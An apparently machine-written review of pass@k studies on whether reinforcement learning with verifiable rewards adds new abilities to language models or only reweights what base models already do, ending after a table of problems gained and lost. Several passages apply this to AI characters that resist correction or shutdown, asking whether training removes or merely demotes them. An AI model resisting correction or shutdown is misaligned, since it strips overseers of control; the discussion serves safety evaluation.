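# Pass@k evidence on whether reinforcement learning creates new behavior or reweights what the base model already does

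## What pass@k measures and what would count as new behavior

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It produces an answer by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities and adding it to the text. Sampling again from the same prompt usually gives a different answer. Pretraining fits the network to an enormous body of text. Post-training covers all later training, including supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and an algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The base model is the model a given training run starts from. It is usually a purely pretrained model, but some runs start from one that has already learned from a stronger model's outputs.

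Reinforcement learning makes language models much better at solving math and programming problems on the first try, but this improvement doesn't show whether they have gained new abilities. A model that solves a problem in 1 of 100 attempts before training and 90 of 100 afterwards has become far more reliable at something it could already do. To distinguish this from a gain in ability, researchers give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and count the problems each solves at least once. This statistic is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

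The dispute also matters outside mathematics, because a base model can portray many characters, including machines that resist correction or shutdown. A developer who trains a model to accept correction and shutdown would want to know whether the training removed these characters or only made them rare.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Most of the experiments concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program called the verifier compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against unit tests, and returns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as maximizing the expected reward over a distribution of prompts in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the study that made pass@k central to this debate. The verifier doesn't grade the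 reasoning that leads to the answer, and the model sees no correct solutions to imitate, so it can learn only from its own attempts.

The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect and credits an attempt for beating the estimate. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each one an "advantage":

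advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and one succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Every token gets the advantage of its whole attempt, so the update makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. A clipping rule limits how far a single update pushes these probabilities, and the original version also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

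If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The account of the algorithm in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so every advantage is zero and the rewards on that problem contribute nothing to the model's update. The same happens if all eight succeed, because the advantage depends entirely on how an attempt compares with the others on the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The implementation in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects only samples with nonzero advantage and updates the model once it has a full batch of them. Such ties are characteristic of pass-or-fail rewards. *DeepSeekMath* scored attempts with a learned reward model, whose graded scores would seldom be exactly equal.

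If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.02, this happens in 85 percent of groups of eight, the size Yue and colleagues used in their controlled runs, and in 27 percent of groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. At p = 0.001, it happens in 94 percent of groups of 64. Success rates on such problems can still change because all problems share the same network weights, and an update that makes a method more likely on one problem may help or hurt on another.

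### Counting successes over many attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. If each attempt at a given problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is ordinary accuracy at k = 1, and at large k it estimates coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

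Pass@k has to be computed for each problem before averaging across problems. A model that always solves the first of two problems and never the second has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does a model that solves each of them half the time. At k = 10, the first model still scores 0.5, while the second scores 0.999. Accuracy on a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to coverage.

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues credit the measure to Kulal and colleagues and use it to test Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex solved 28.8 percent of them with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100. The problems varied widely in difficulty. On three that the paper prints, a single sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even at 0.005,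 100 samples give a 39 percent chance of at least one success.

Nobody observes p directly. An experimenter draws n samples, finds c correct ones and has to estimate pass@k from those two numbers. Putting c/n in place of p looks natural but gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues use instead

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of k-sized subsets of the samples that contain no success. With n = 8, c = 1 and k = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 subsets of four, and C(7, 4) = 35 of them leave out the one correct sample, so the estimate is 1 − 35/70 = 0.5. The naive formula gives 1 − (7/8)^4, or 0.41. It amounts to drawing four times with replacement from the eight samples, so that the same failure can turn up twice. Chen and colleagues prove that the subset formula equals 1 − (1 − p)^k on average,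 for any p, as long as n is at least k. They drew 200 samples per problem to estimate values of k up to 100.

Pass@k overstates how useful a model is in practice, because it assumes an oracle that picks out the correct sample. Yue and colleagues chose it because they wanted to know which problems a model can solve at all. They acknowledge two weaknesses. In mathematics, a model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts make such lucky answers more likely. At an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so a claim about what a model can solve is meaningful only at a stated and realistic k.

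Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its choices over possible tokens. Chen and colleagues found that a model with 679 million parameters did best at a temperature of 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, where variety helps. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, also treats the limit on answer length as part of what is being measured, because an answer cut off before its conclusion is scored as a failure.

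### A crossover with two problems

A hypothetical benchmark has one easy problem and one hard one. The base model solves the easy problem in 30 percent of attempts and the hard one in 2 percent. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on the easy problem to 90 percent and lowers it on the hard one to zero.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.495 |
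| 4 | 0.419 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.863 | 0.500 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate as the base model on one attempt. It falls behind by the seventh attempt, and at 256 attempts the base model solves nearly all the problems while the trained model still solves only half. This pattern, with the trained model ahead at small k and the base model ahead at large k, is called a crossover. The hard problem is now locked, meaning that the base model sometimes solves it but the trained model no longer does in any sample.

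A crossover is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, a reader can't tell from the curve whether an ability is lost or very rare. If training had left the hard problem with a success rate of 0.0001 instead of zero, the trained model would score 0.513 at k = 256, and the difference would be hard to see on a plot. Second, the curve averages over problems. A trained model that loses thirty problems out of a thousand and gains ten has lower coverage than the base model, even though it solves ten problems that the base model did not. Only a problem-by-problem comparison can show whether a model gained any problems.

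### What an ideal update would do

Theorists often simplify the training by assuming that the model ends up with exactly the probabilities that maximize expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is a weight b times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. The divergence is zero when training leaves the probabilities unchanged.

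For a fixed prompt, write π₀(y) for the base model's probability of output y, π(y) for the trained model's and r(y) for the reward. The quantity to maximize is

Σ π(y) r(y) − b Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Differentiating with respect to π(y), with a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives r(y) − b log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − b − λ = 0. The terms b and λ are the same for every output, so log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y)/b plus a constant, and

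π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z makes the total come to 1. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, derive the same solution, writing the inverse of b where b stands here.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct output by exp(1/b)/Z and that of every incorrect one by 1/Z. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of exp(1/b), and their logarithm rises by 1/b. If p = 0.001 and b = 0.2, the odds grow by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, from about 0.001 to 0.149, which gives a success rate of about 0.13.

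Under this ideal, no crossover could happen. Training makes success more likely on every problem that the base model solves sometimes but not always, so the trained model leads at every k. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the tilt multiplies the total probability of correct answers by exp(1/b)/Z, which is never below 1, so the tilt itself cannot shrink that probability, although their appendix suggests it can. An observed crossover must come from departures from the ideal in real training. Yang says these include groups where every attempt fails and problems where wrong answers dominate.

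### Where "new" begins

Under the formula, an output with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because zero times any factor is zero. Wu and colleagues argue that the same holds for training on a model's own samples, because an output that never appears can never earn a reward. This does not prove that RLVR cannot create anything, because, as they point out, no output has a probability of exactly zero in practice. The last step of the network, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, and an exponential is always positive. Every finite string of tokens therefore has some probability in every model, so in this strict sense training never adds or removes an output.

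Yue and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Yang all evaluate with a top-p value of 0.95. At each step, the sampler keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95 percent of the probability and discards the rest. A solution that requires a discarded token will therefore never appear, no matter how many attempts are sampled, even though the softmax gives it a positive probability.

A useful definition of new behavior needs a probability threshold. Wu and colleagues define a model's empirical support on a prompt as the set of correct answers it produces with probability above a small cutoff ε. They count chains of reasoning that reach the same verified answer as one answer. Sharpening then means raising the probability of outputs that the base model already produces at an observable rate. Expansion means making an output observable when the base model did not produce it within the stated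 number of attempts.

When a base model never produces an answer, the number of samples determines how small we can conclude the answer's probability is. If an answer has probability p, the chance that it appears in none of k samples is (1 − p)^k. This chance is at least 0.05 only when p is at most about −ln(0.05)/k, or roughly 3/k, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero successes in 8,192 samples, the larger of the two sample counts Wu and colleagues used in mathematics, puts p below about 0.00037 at 95 percent confidence. Zero in 256 samples only puts it below about 0.012, so a base model that fails a problem in all 256 attempts may still solve it once in a hundred attempts on average.

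Reweighting alone can therefore look like new behavior. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability 0.0001. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is only 2.5 percent. The idealized update with b = 0.2 multiplies the odds of success by 148, which raises the success rate to about 0.015 and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts to 98 percent. An experimenter would very likely find that only the trained model solves the problem, and the definition above would count this as expansion, even though training only reweighted what the base model could already do.

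Wu and colleagues also offer a theorem that RLVR cannot raise an answer's probability from below the cutoff ε to above it. The theorem assumes that answers below the cutoff never turn up as successes during training, and it limits the growth in their probability by other routes to a factor of exp(2ηTK), where η is the step size, T the length of the answer in tokens and K the number of updates. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, 1,000 updates and a step size of one in a million, that factor is exp(20), or nearly half a billion. The proof eliminates the effect of this factor by letting ε shrink toward zero, but an experiment has a fixed ε. The theorem therefore does not rule out expansion in practice, and their own counts include some cases of it.

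Those counts are noisy. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 8,192 in both models, each model has a 63 percent chance of producing it at least once in 8,192 samples. About 23 percent of such answers would look like gains and another 23 percent like losses, even though training did not change their probability. Near the cutoff, an imbalance between gains and losses is therefore stronger evidence of a change than the presence of either.

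### From solutions to characters

A character, which many papers call a persona, is a consistent pattern of traits and aims that a model can portray across contexts. It isn't tied to one right answer as a solution is. Many different replies could portray a machine that schemes to avoid shutdown, and the probability of that character on a given prompt is the sum of the probabilities of those replies. The distinctions above also apply to characters once someone has decided how to recognize them.

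Demotion means lowering a character's probability while it stays observable within a stated number of samples. Practical removal means lowering that probability until the character does not appear in any feasible number of samples under stated prompts. Addition, the counterpart of expansion, means that training makes a character observable when the base model did not show it within the stated number of samples.

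Under the idealized formula, demoting a behavior far enough removes it in practice. Suppose a base model portrays a shutdown-resisting character in 2 percent of its replies to some prompt, and training gives those replies a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1. With b = 0.2, the character's share falls to about 1 in 7,300, so tens of thousands of samples will probably still include it. With b = 0.05, it falls to about 1 in 24 billion. Both cases are the same kind of reweighting, and the softmax never brings the share to exactly zero, but for most purposes a character that appears once in 24 billion replies is gone.

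The definition should include the prompts because they can change a character's probability as much as training does. A character that never appears after a neutral question may appear often after an opening that describes it, so a claim that training removed a character applies only to the prompts tested. Likewise, a claim that training added a character requires testing the base and trained models on the same prompts.

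How many samples are feasible depends on who is drawing them. An evaluator who sees no resisting reply in 8,192 samples has shown, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate of such replies is below 0.00037. A million conversations of the same kind could still include about 370 of them.

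## The 2025 finding that base models overtake their trained versions

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions on every mathematics benchmark they tried, once both had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. *DeepSeekMath* had described a similar pattern a year earlier, but only for one instruction-tuned model and two benchmarks, as Yue and colleagues note on their project page. Their study covered several model families, sizes and kinds of task, and was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025. They also drew a stronger conclusion from this pattern, that the trained models' solutions already existed in the base models.

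### Models, benchmarks and sampling

Most of the mathematics comparisons use models that other groups had trained and released. The SimpleRLZoo project supplied trained versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Its developers applied GRPO directly to the purely pretrained models, using grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH, and rewarded only correct final answers. Yue and colleagues added Oat-Zero-7B, which started from a mathematical variant of Qwen2.5, and DAPO-32B. Both were known for strong results on AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

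The base models used for programming and visual reasoning had already had some post-training. CodeR1-Zero started from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. DeepCoder-14B started from a Qwen model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. For visual reasoning, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images, on geometry problems with diagrams. They tested it on two sets of visual mathematics problems after removing the multiple-choice questions.

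Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer, or about twice that for the DeepCoder pair. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples. Researchers usually give a purely pretrained model a few such examples, because without them it often produces badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Leaving them out handicaps the base model most at small k, and some of the trained model's advantage on the first attempt may come from having learned the expected format. But the base model's lead at large k can't come from a favorable prompt. The temperature also seems fair. The base model got worse above 1.0 and the trained model changed little across settings, so they picked a value at which both did well.

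### The crossing curves

The trained models lead at k = 1, but the base models' scores rise faster as k increases. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model is about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. On AIME24, the stronger trained models begin nearly 30 points ahead but eventually fall behind. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning. In their NeurIPS talk, they extended the conclusion to Magistral Medium, a near-frontier model trained purely with RLVR, though they called that experiment preliminary. Yang later re-examined the crossovers and found that most of them lack statistical support.

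Released models also differ in their training data and settings, which makes it hard to say what causes a crossover. Yue and colleagues therefore ran their own training on Qwen2.5-7B. They used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH-Rule, a collection of olympiad-level problems with checkable answers, and held out another 821 for testing. MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, served as a test on less closely related material. They used no KL penalty. The results for GRPO, in percent, were:

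| Training steps | Training set, pass@1 | Training set, pass@256 | Held-out set, pass@1 | Held-out set, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues emphasize that pass@1 on the training set rises from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 falls. But 26.1 is the score after 150 steps. The untrained model scored 9.9, so the full gain in pass@1 is about twice the difference between those two scores. By step 450, the model's coverage of the held-out set has fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 of the set's 821 problems.

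Most of that loss came late in training, when the model was gaining little on new problems. The first 150 steps raised held-out accuracy by 14.9 points and lowered coverage by 0.8 points, though coverage on MATH500 rose by a point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 16.4 points on the training set but only 3.2 on the held-out set, and held-out coverage fell by another 4.4 points. If each step used one batch of 256 problems, the model went through its 2,000 training problems about 58 times. Overfitting to a small training set could therefore explain part of the lost coverage, and a run with more varied problems might lose less.

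The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared GRPO, PPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. To measure how much room for improvement remained, they subtracted each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On the held-out problems, the six trained models solved 23.8 to 28.1 percent in one attempt, more than 40 points below the 69.1 percent that the base model solved in 256 attempts. On MATH500 the gap was only 21 to 23 points.

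This measure compares one attempt with 256, so it shows how unreliable the trained models still are, but not whether they have lost coverage. With 256 attempts per problem, the six trained models solved between 67.0 and 69.7 percent of the held-out problems, and three of them did slightly better than the base model. On MATH500, all six did slightly better than the base model. At this stage of training, the controlled runs show large gains in reliability and almost no change in coverage.

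Two variations gave less clear results. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is odd, because the penalty should keep the model closer to the base model, which has wider coverage. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly, perhaps because fewer groups contained only failures. However, that run stopped after 220 steps, before its accuracy had leveled off, so it may have kept more coverage only because it had trained less.

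### Three arguments that the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues support their stronger conclusion with three kinds of evidence, the first of which is a problem-by-problem comparison of Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRLZoo version:

| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Both solve | Only base solves | Only trained solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 1,024 | 19 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
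| MATH500 | 128 | 462 | 18 | 5 | 15 |

The base model solves every AIME24 problem that the trained model solves, and nearly all of those it solves on MATH500. Yue and colleagues also list which problems CodeR1-Zero and its base model solve in one stretch of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Both models solve 19 problems, the base model alone solves another four, and the trained model alone solves one.

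The MATH500 result is good evidence of a net loss. If training were as likely to gain a problem as to lose one, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur only about 1 percent of the time. The 4 to 0 split on AIME24 is weaker evidence, since one that uneven would occur one time in eight. Training could still have added some abilities despite a net loss. Failing a problem in all 128 attempts only puts the base model's success rate below about 2.3 percent, so the five problems that only the trained model solved could be newly solvable or ones that the base model solves rarely. The comparison also counts only which problems each model solves, so it would miss any new method the trained model found for a problem the base model could already solve.

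Whether training appears to expand a model's abilities or only sharpen them can depend on how many attempts the base model gets. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that the model, also trained with RLVR, solved four AIME24 problems that its distilled base model failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues kept sampling from that base model, which solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. One success in 5,120 attempts suggests a rate of about 0.0002, too low to be of much use, so even if training only sharpened this ability, it made a practical difference.

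Their second argument uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a piece of text. For a response of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, to a problem x, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the problem and the earlier tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 on that text, and a lower value means that the text is more predictable. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version. They then computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. Its values for the trained model's responses matched the lower part of the range for its own responses. They also found that these values fell as training went on, and they concluded that the base model was highly likely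 to generate such responses itself.

A solution's low perplexity under the base model doesn't show that the base model would have found it, because perplexity averages over tokens and a solution can depend on just a few of them. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, of which the base model gives 995 a probability of 0.95 and five a probability of 0.001. Its perplexity is about 1.09, lower than the 1.18 of an ordinary response in which every token has a probability of 0.85. Yet the base model would produce all five unlikely tokens only once in 10^15 attempts, and a sampler with a top-p of 0.95 would probably discard them altogether. If those tokens introduce the key idea of a proof, the base model will never find that proof in practice, even though it gives most of the text a high probability. The perplexity results do suggest that training made the model write more like the base model at its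 most predictable, which fits sharpening, but they come from only two problems.

Third, Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning. They took problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts and read every solution with a correct answer. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. For the trained model, the count was 23 out of 25. In visual reasoning, both models had valid reasoning for seven of eight problems.

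AIME24 needed more care because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a model can sometimes guess. Yue and colleagues first had the base model answer without reasoning and removed the problems it occasionally got right, which left 18 of the 30. The base model solved seven of these only rarely. The solution to one skipped steps, which left its validity unclear, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution. The trained model solved six only rarely and had a valid solution for four of them.

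Of the three arguments, this one bears most directly on whether the base model can reason its way to an answer, and it shows that rare successes are often real. It doesn't establish what share of the correct answers came from valid reasoning, since one good solution was enough for a problem to count. The standard for "valid" also matters, because a reader who cares about the method might accept a solution that a strict grader would reject. For example, Yue and colleagues print as correct one of the base model's solutions to an AIME24 problem about the possessions of a town's residents. After two failed attempts, the model sets up the right equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then writes 805 where it should have 905, and the two errors cancel to give the correct answer, 73.

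### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues also tested whether distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, has the same limit. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and compared it with its base model, Oat-Zero-7B, and an ordinary instruction-tuned version. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that the distilled model had learned reasoning patterns from DeepSeek-R1 that the base model lacked.

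The distilled model stays ahead of the base model even at large k, which makes the crossovers more convincing as evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. This result rules out the explanation that every kind of post-training makes a model's answers so uniform that it falls behind there.

The contrast is weaker evidence about whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities. DeepSeek-R1 got much of its reasoning ability from large-scale RLVR, so some of the patterns that were new to the 7-billion-parameter student may have come from reinforcement learning on a much bigger model. Testing this would require comparing R1 with its own base model. Yue and colleagues say on their project page that they were working on such a comparison, between DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

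### How far the authors take the claim

Yue and colleagues state their claim more strongly in some places than in others. On the project page, they describe the results as proof that RLVR improves sampling efficiency and not reasoning capacity. In the questions and answers on the same page, they deny claiming that reinforcement learning can't take reasoning beyond the base model, and they say that larger models and more training data could change the outcome. In the paper, they limit the conclusion to "current" RLVR methods. The evidence best supports the later version from their conference talk, in which they said that these methods "rarely" expand what a model can solve and referred specifically to the open-source community.

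They explain the limit by comparing language models with AlphaGo, which learned through reinforcement learning to play Go moves that no human expert had expected. They estimate that a language model has roughly 10^10,000 possible outputs, against 10^768 for Go. A language model that started from random behavior would almost never write a correct solution and earn a reward. Pretraining solves this problem by steering the model toward sensible text, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to what it already tends to write. Attempts that stray far from this usually fail, so training makes them less likely.

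The experiments also leave out much of what reinforcement learning could involve. The model writes one complete answer and is graded once, with no chance to try something, see the result and revise. Yue and colleagues suggest that multi-turn interaction with an environment could give a model experiences that its pretraining did not contain. They also propose better exploration methods, feedback on intermediate steps, and training problems at the edge of what the model can do.

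### The lucky-guess objection

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models look better than they are at large k because they often reach correct answers by bad reasoning. On AIME, for example, someone picking whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have a 64 percent chance of hitting a problem's answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. On some problems, a base model's guesses will be much better than random.

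One of their examples concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The solution from the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, includes the false claim that the rhombus must be a square. It then places the intersection of the diagonals away from the origin, although the diagonals meet at the origin in the problem. The solution still reaches the correct answer, 480, so pass@k counts it as a success.

Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before the answer, are correct. The formula is the same as for pass@k, with the number of fully correct samples in place of the number of correct answers. Because there were too many solutions to check by hand, Wen and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. They instructed it to go through each solution step by step, look for missing steps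 and errors in calculation, logic and concepts, and finish with a yes or no. The judge evaluated each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues report the results under three rules, which accept a solution if at least one, a majority or all of the verdicts are positive. They also inspected by hand some of the cases in which a model had a few correct answers but no reasoning that the judge accepted.

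Wen and colleagues applied both pass@k and CoT-Pass@K to the base model Qwen2.5-32B and its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained one and in places overtook it. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized its solutions. On MATH500 and the competition problems of AMC23, the base model could reason correctly with enough attempts, and the gap was small. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva's many physics problems and free-form answers, since DAPO had trained only on math problems with whole-number answers.

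The evidence for expansion in mathematics therefore comes from two AIME exams and depends on the judge. A short solution may fail because it leaves out steps, even when its idea is right, so a model that learned to write out more of its work could score higher without learning any new mathematics. Judging each solution three times also gives less protection against error than it seems to. Wen and colleagues calculate that the chance of wrongly accepting a bad solution shrinks exponentially with the number of verdicts if all must be positive, but this assumes independent errors, and the same judge will often repeat its mistake on the same text.

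Their theoretical argument explains how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answer. It assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose sound reasoning succeeds 90 percent of the time, flawed reasoning succeeds 10 percent of the time, and a fifth of the model's attempts are sound. The average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is about 0.44, so in a large group sound attempts get an average advantage of about 1.46 and flawed ones about −0.36. GRPO therefore makes sound reasoning more common. This only reweights attempts the model already makes, so the theorem is compatible with sharpening and doesn't itself show that RLVR creates anything new.

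The process also doesn't eliminate bad reasoning, because a flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer earns the full reward. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most training questions correctly almost every time. Yet for the median question in this group, the judge still rejected the reasoning behind about 30 percent of the correct answers. The reward can no longer correct that reasoning once every attempt in a group succeeds, because there are no failures left for comparison.

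The hand checks by Yue and colleagues answer part of the objection. They show that a 7-billion-parameter base model had valid reasoning for most of the AIME24 problems it rarely solved and that its trained version did no better, so requiring sound reasoning would not have put the trained model ahead on those problems. But Wen and colleagues found their gap with a different pair of models, more than four times as large, and with a judge that would probably have rejected the solution with the two canceling errors. Neither study therefore shows whether the other's base model reached its correct answers through sound reasoning.

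Programming is a cleaner test because a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their trained versions in programming too, so lucky answers can't explain every crossover. Wen and colleagues, however, found the opposite with other trained models. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its distilled base model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1-7B, which started from the same base model, was also ahead on the version they tested, and at large K its advantage came entirely from medium and hard problems. In mathematics, a related model from the same project showed no clear advantage at large K, even under CoT-Pass@K. The outcome in programming therefore seems to depend on the training run, possibly because some runs last longer than others.

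## Prolonged training and the count of problems gained and lost

One reply to Yue and colleagues' result is that their controlled runs, which lasted 450 steps, were too short. On this view, reinforcement learning first makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and needs much longer to teach it anything new. The main evidence is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project in which NVIDIA researchers trained a small model for much longer than usual. They claim, as summarized in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), that with prolonged training a model can discover strategies that the base model does not reach even with extensive sampling, particularly in domains where the base model starts out weak.

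NVIDIA released the trained models, so others could test this. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, sampled from two of these models and their shared base model thousands of times per problem. They then counted the problems gained and lost.

### How ProRL keeps a long run going

During long GRPO runs, the model's attempts tend to grow alike until the algorithm has nothing left to compare, and training can become unstable and collapse. ProRL starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and adds four measures to GRPO to address these problems.

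Decoupled clipping sets separate upper and lower limits on how much an update can change a token's probability. Ordinary clipping uses the same fraction for both. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.8 can reach 0.96, but one at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. Raising only the upper limit lets the probabilities of rare tokens grow faster without also letting the update suppress tokens faster. Dynamic sampling discards problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail and draws new ones until the batch is full.

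Both techniques come from DAPO, another variant of GRPO. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared DAPO with plain GRPO on a 104-billion-parameter model. The share of problems on which every attempt failed shrank much faster under DAPO, but training was less stable.

The other two measures work together. A KL penalty stabilizes training by keeping the model close to a reference copy, but progress eventually stops because further gains in reward no longer outweigh the penalty for drifting. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference copy with the current model and continues training.

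In the idealized update, training to the optimum against a fixed reference multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/b), where b is the weight of the penalty. If training reaches the optimum before each reset of the reference, m phases multiply the odds by exp(m/b). With b = 1, one phase raises the odds 2.7-fold and ten phases raise them about 22,000-fold. A problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts would then succeed about 2 percent of the time. This would count as expansion, even though every phase only reweighted existing outputs. In real training, GRPO would almost never sample a one-in-a-million success to reward, so the probability would have to grow through training on related problems.

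### The count of gains and losses

Wu and colleagues sorted problems into four categories: those solved by both the base and trained models, only the trained model, only the base model, or neither. One correct sample was enough to place a problem within a model's empirical support. The smaller models got 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and 2,048 per problem in science, programming, language and factual recall. The 14-billion-parameter models got half as many. On Reasoning Gym, a set of automatically generated puzzles, the budget went up to 16,384 attempts, but the totals below exclude those puzzles.

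| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

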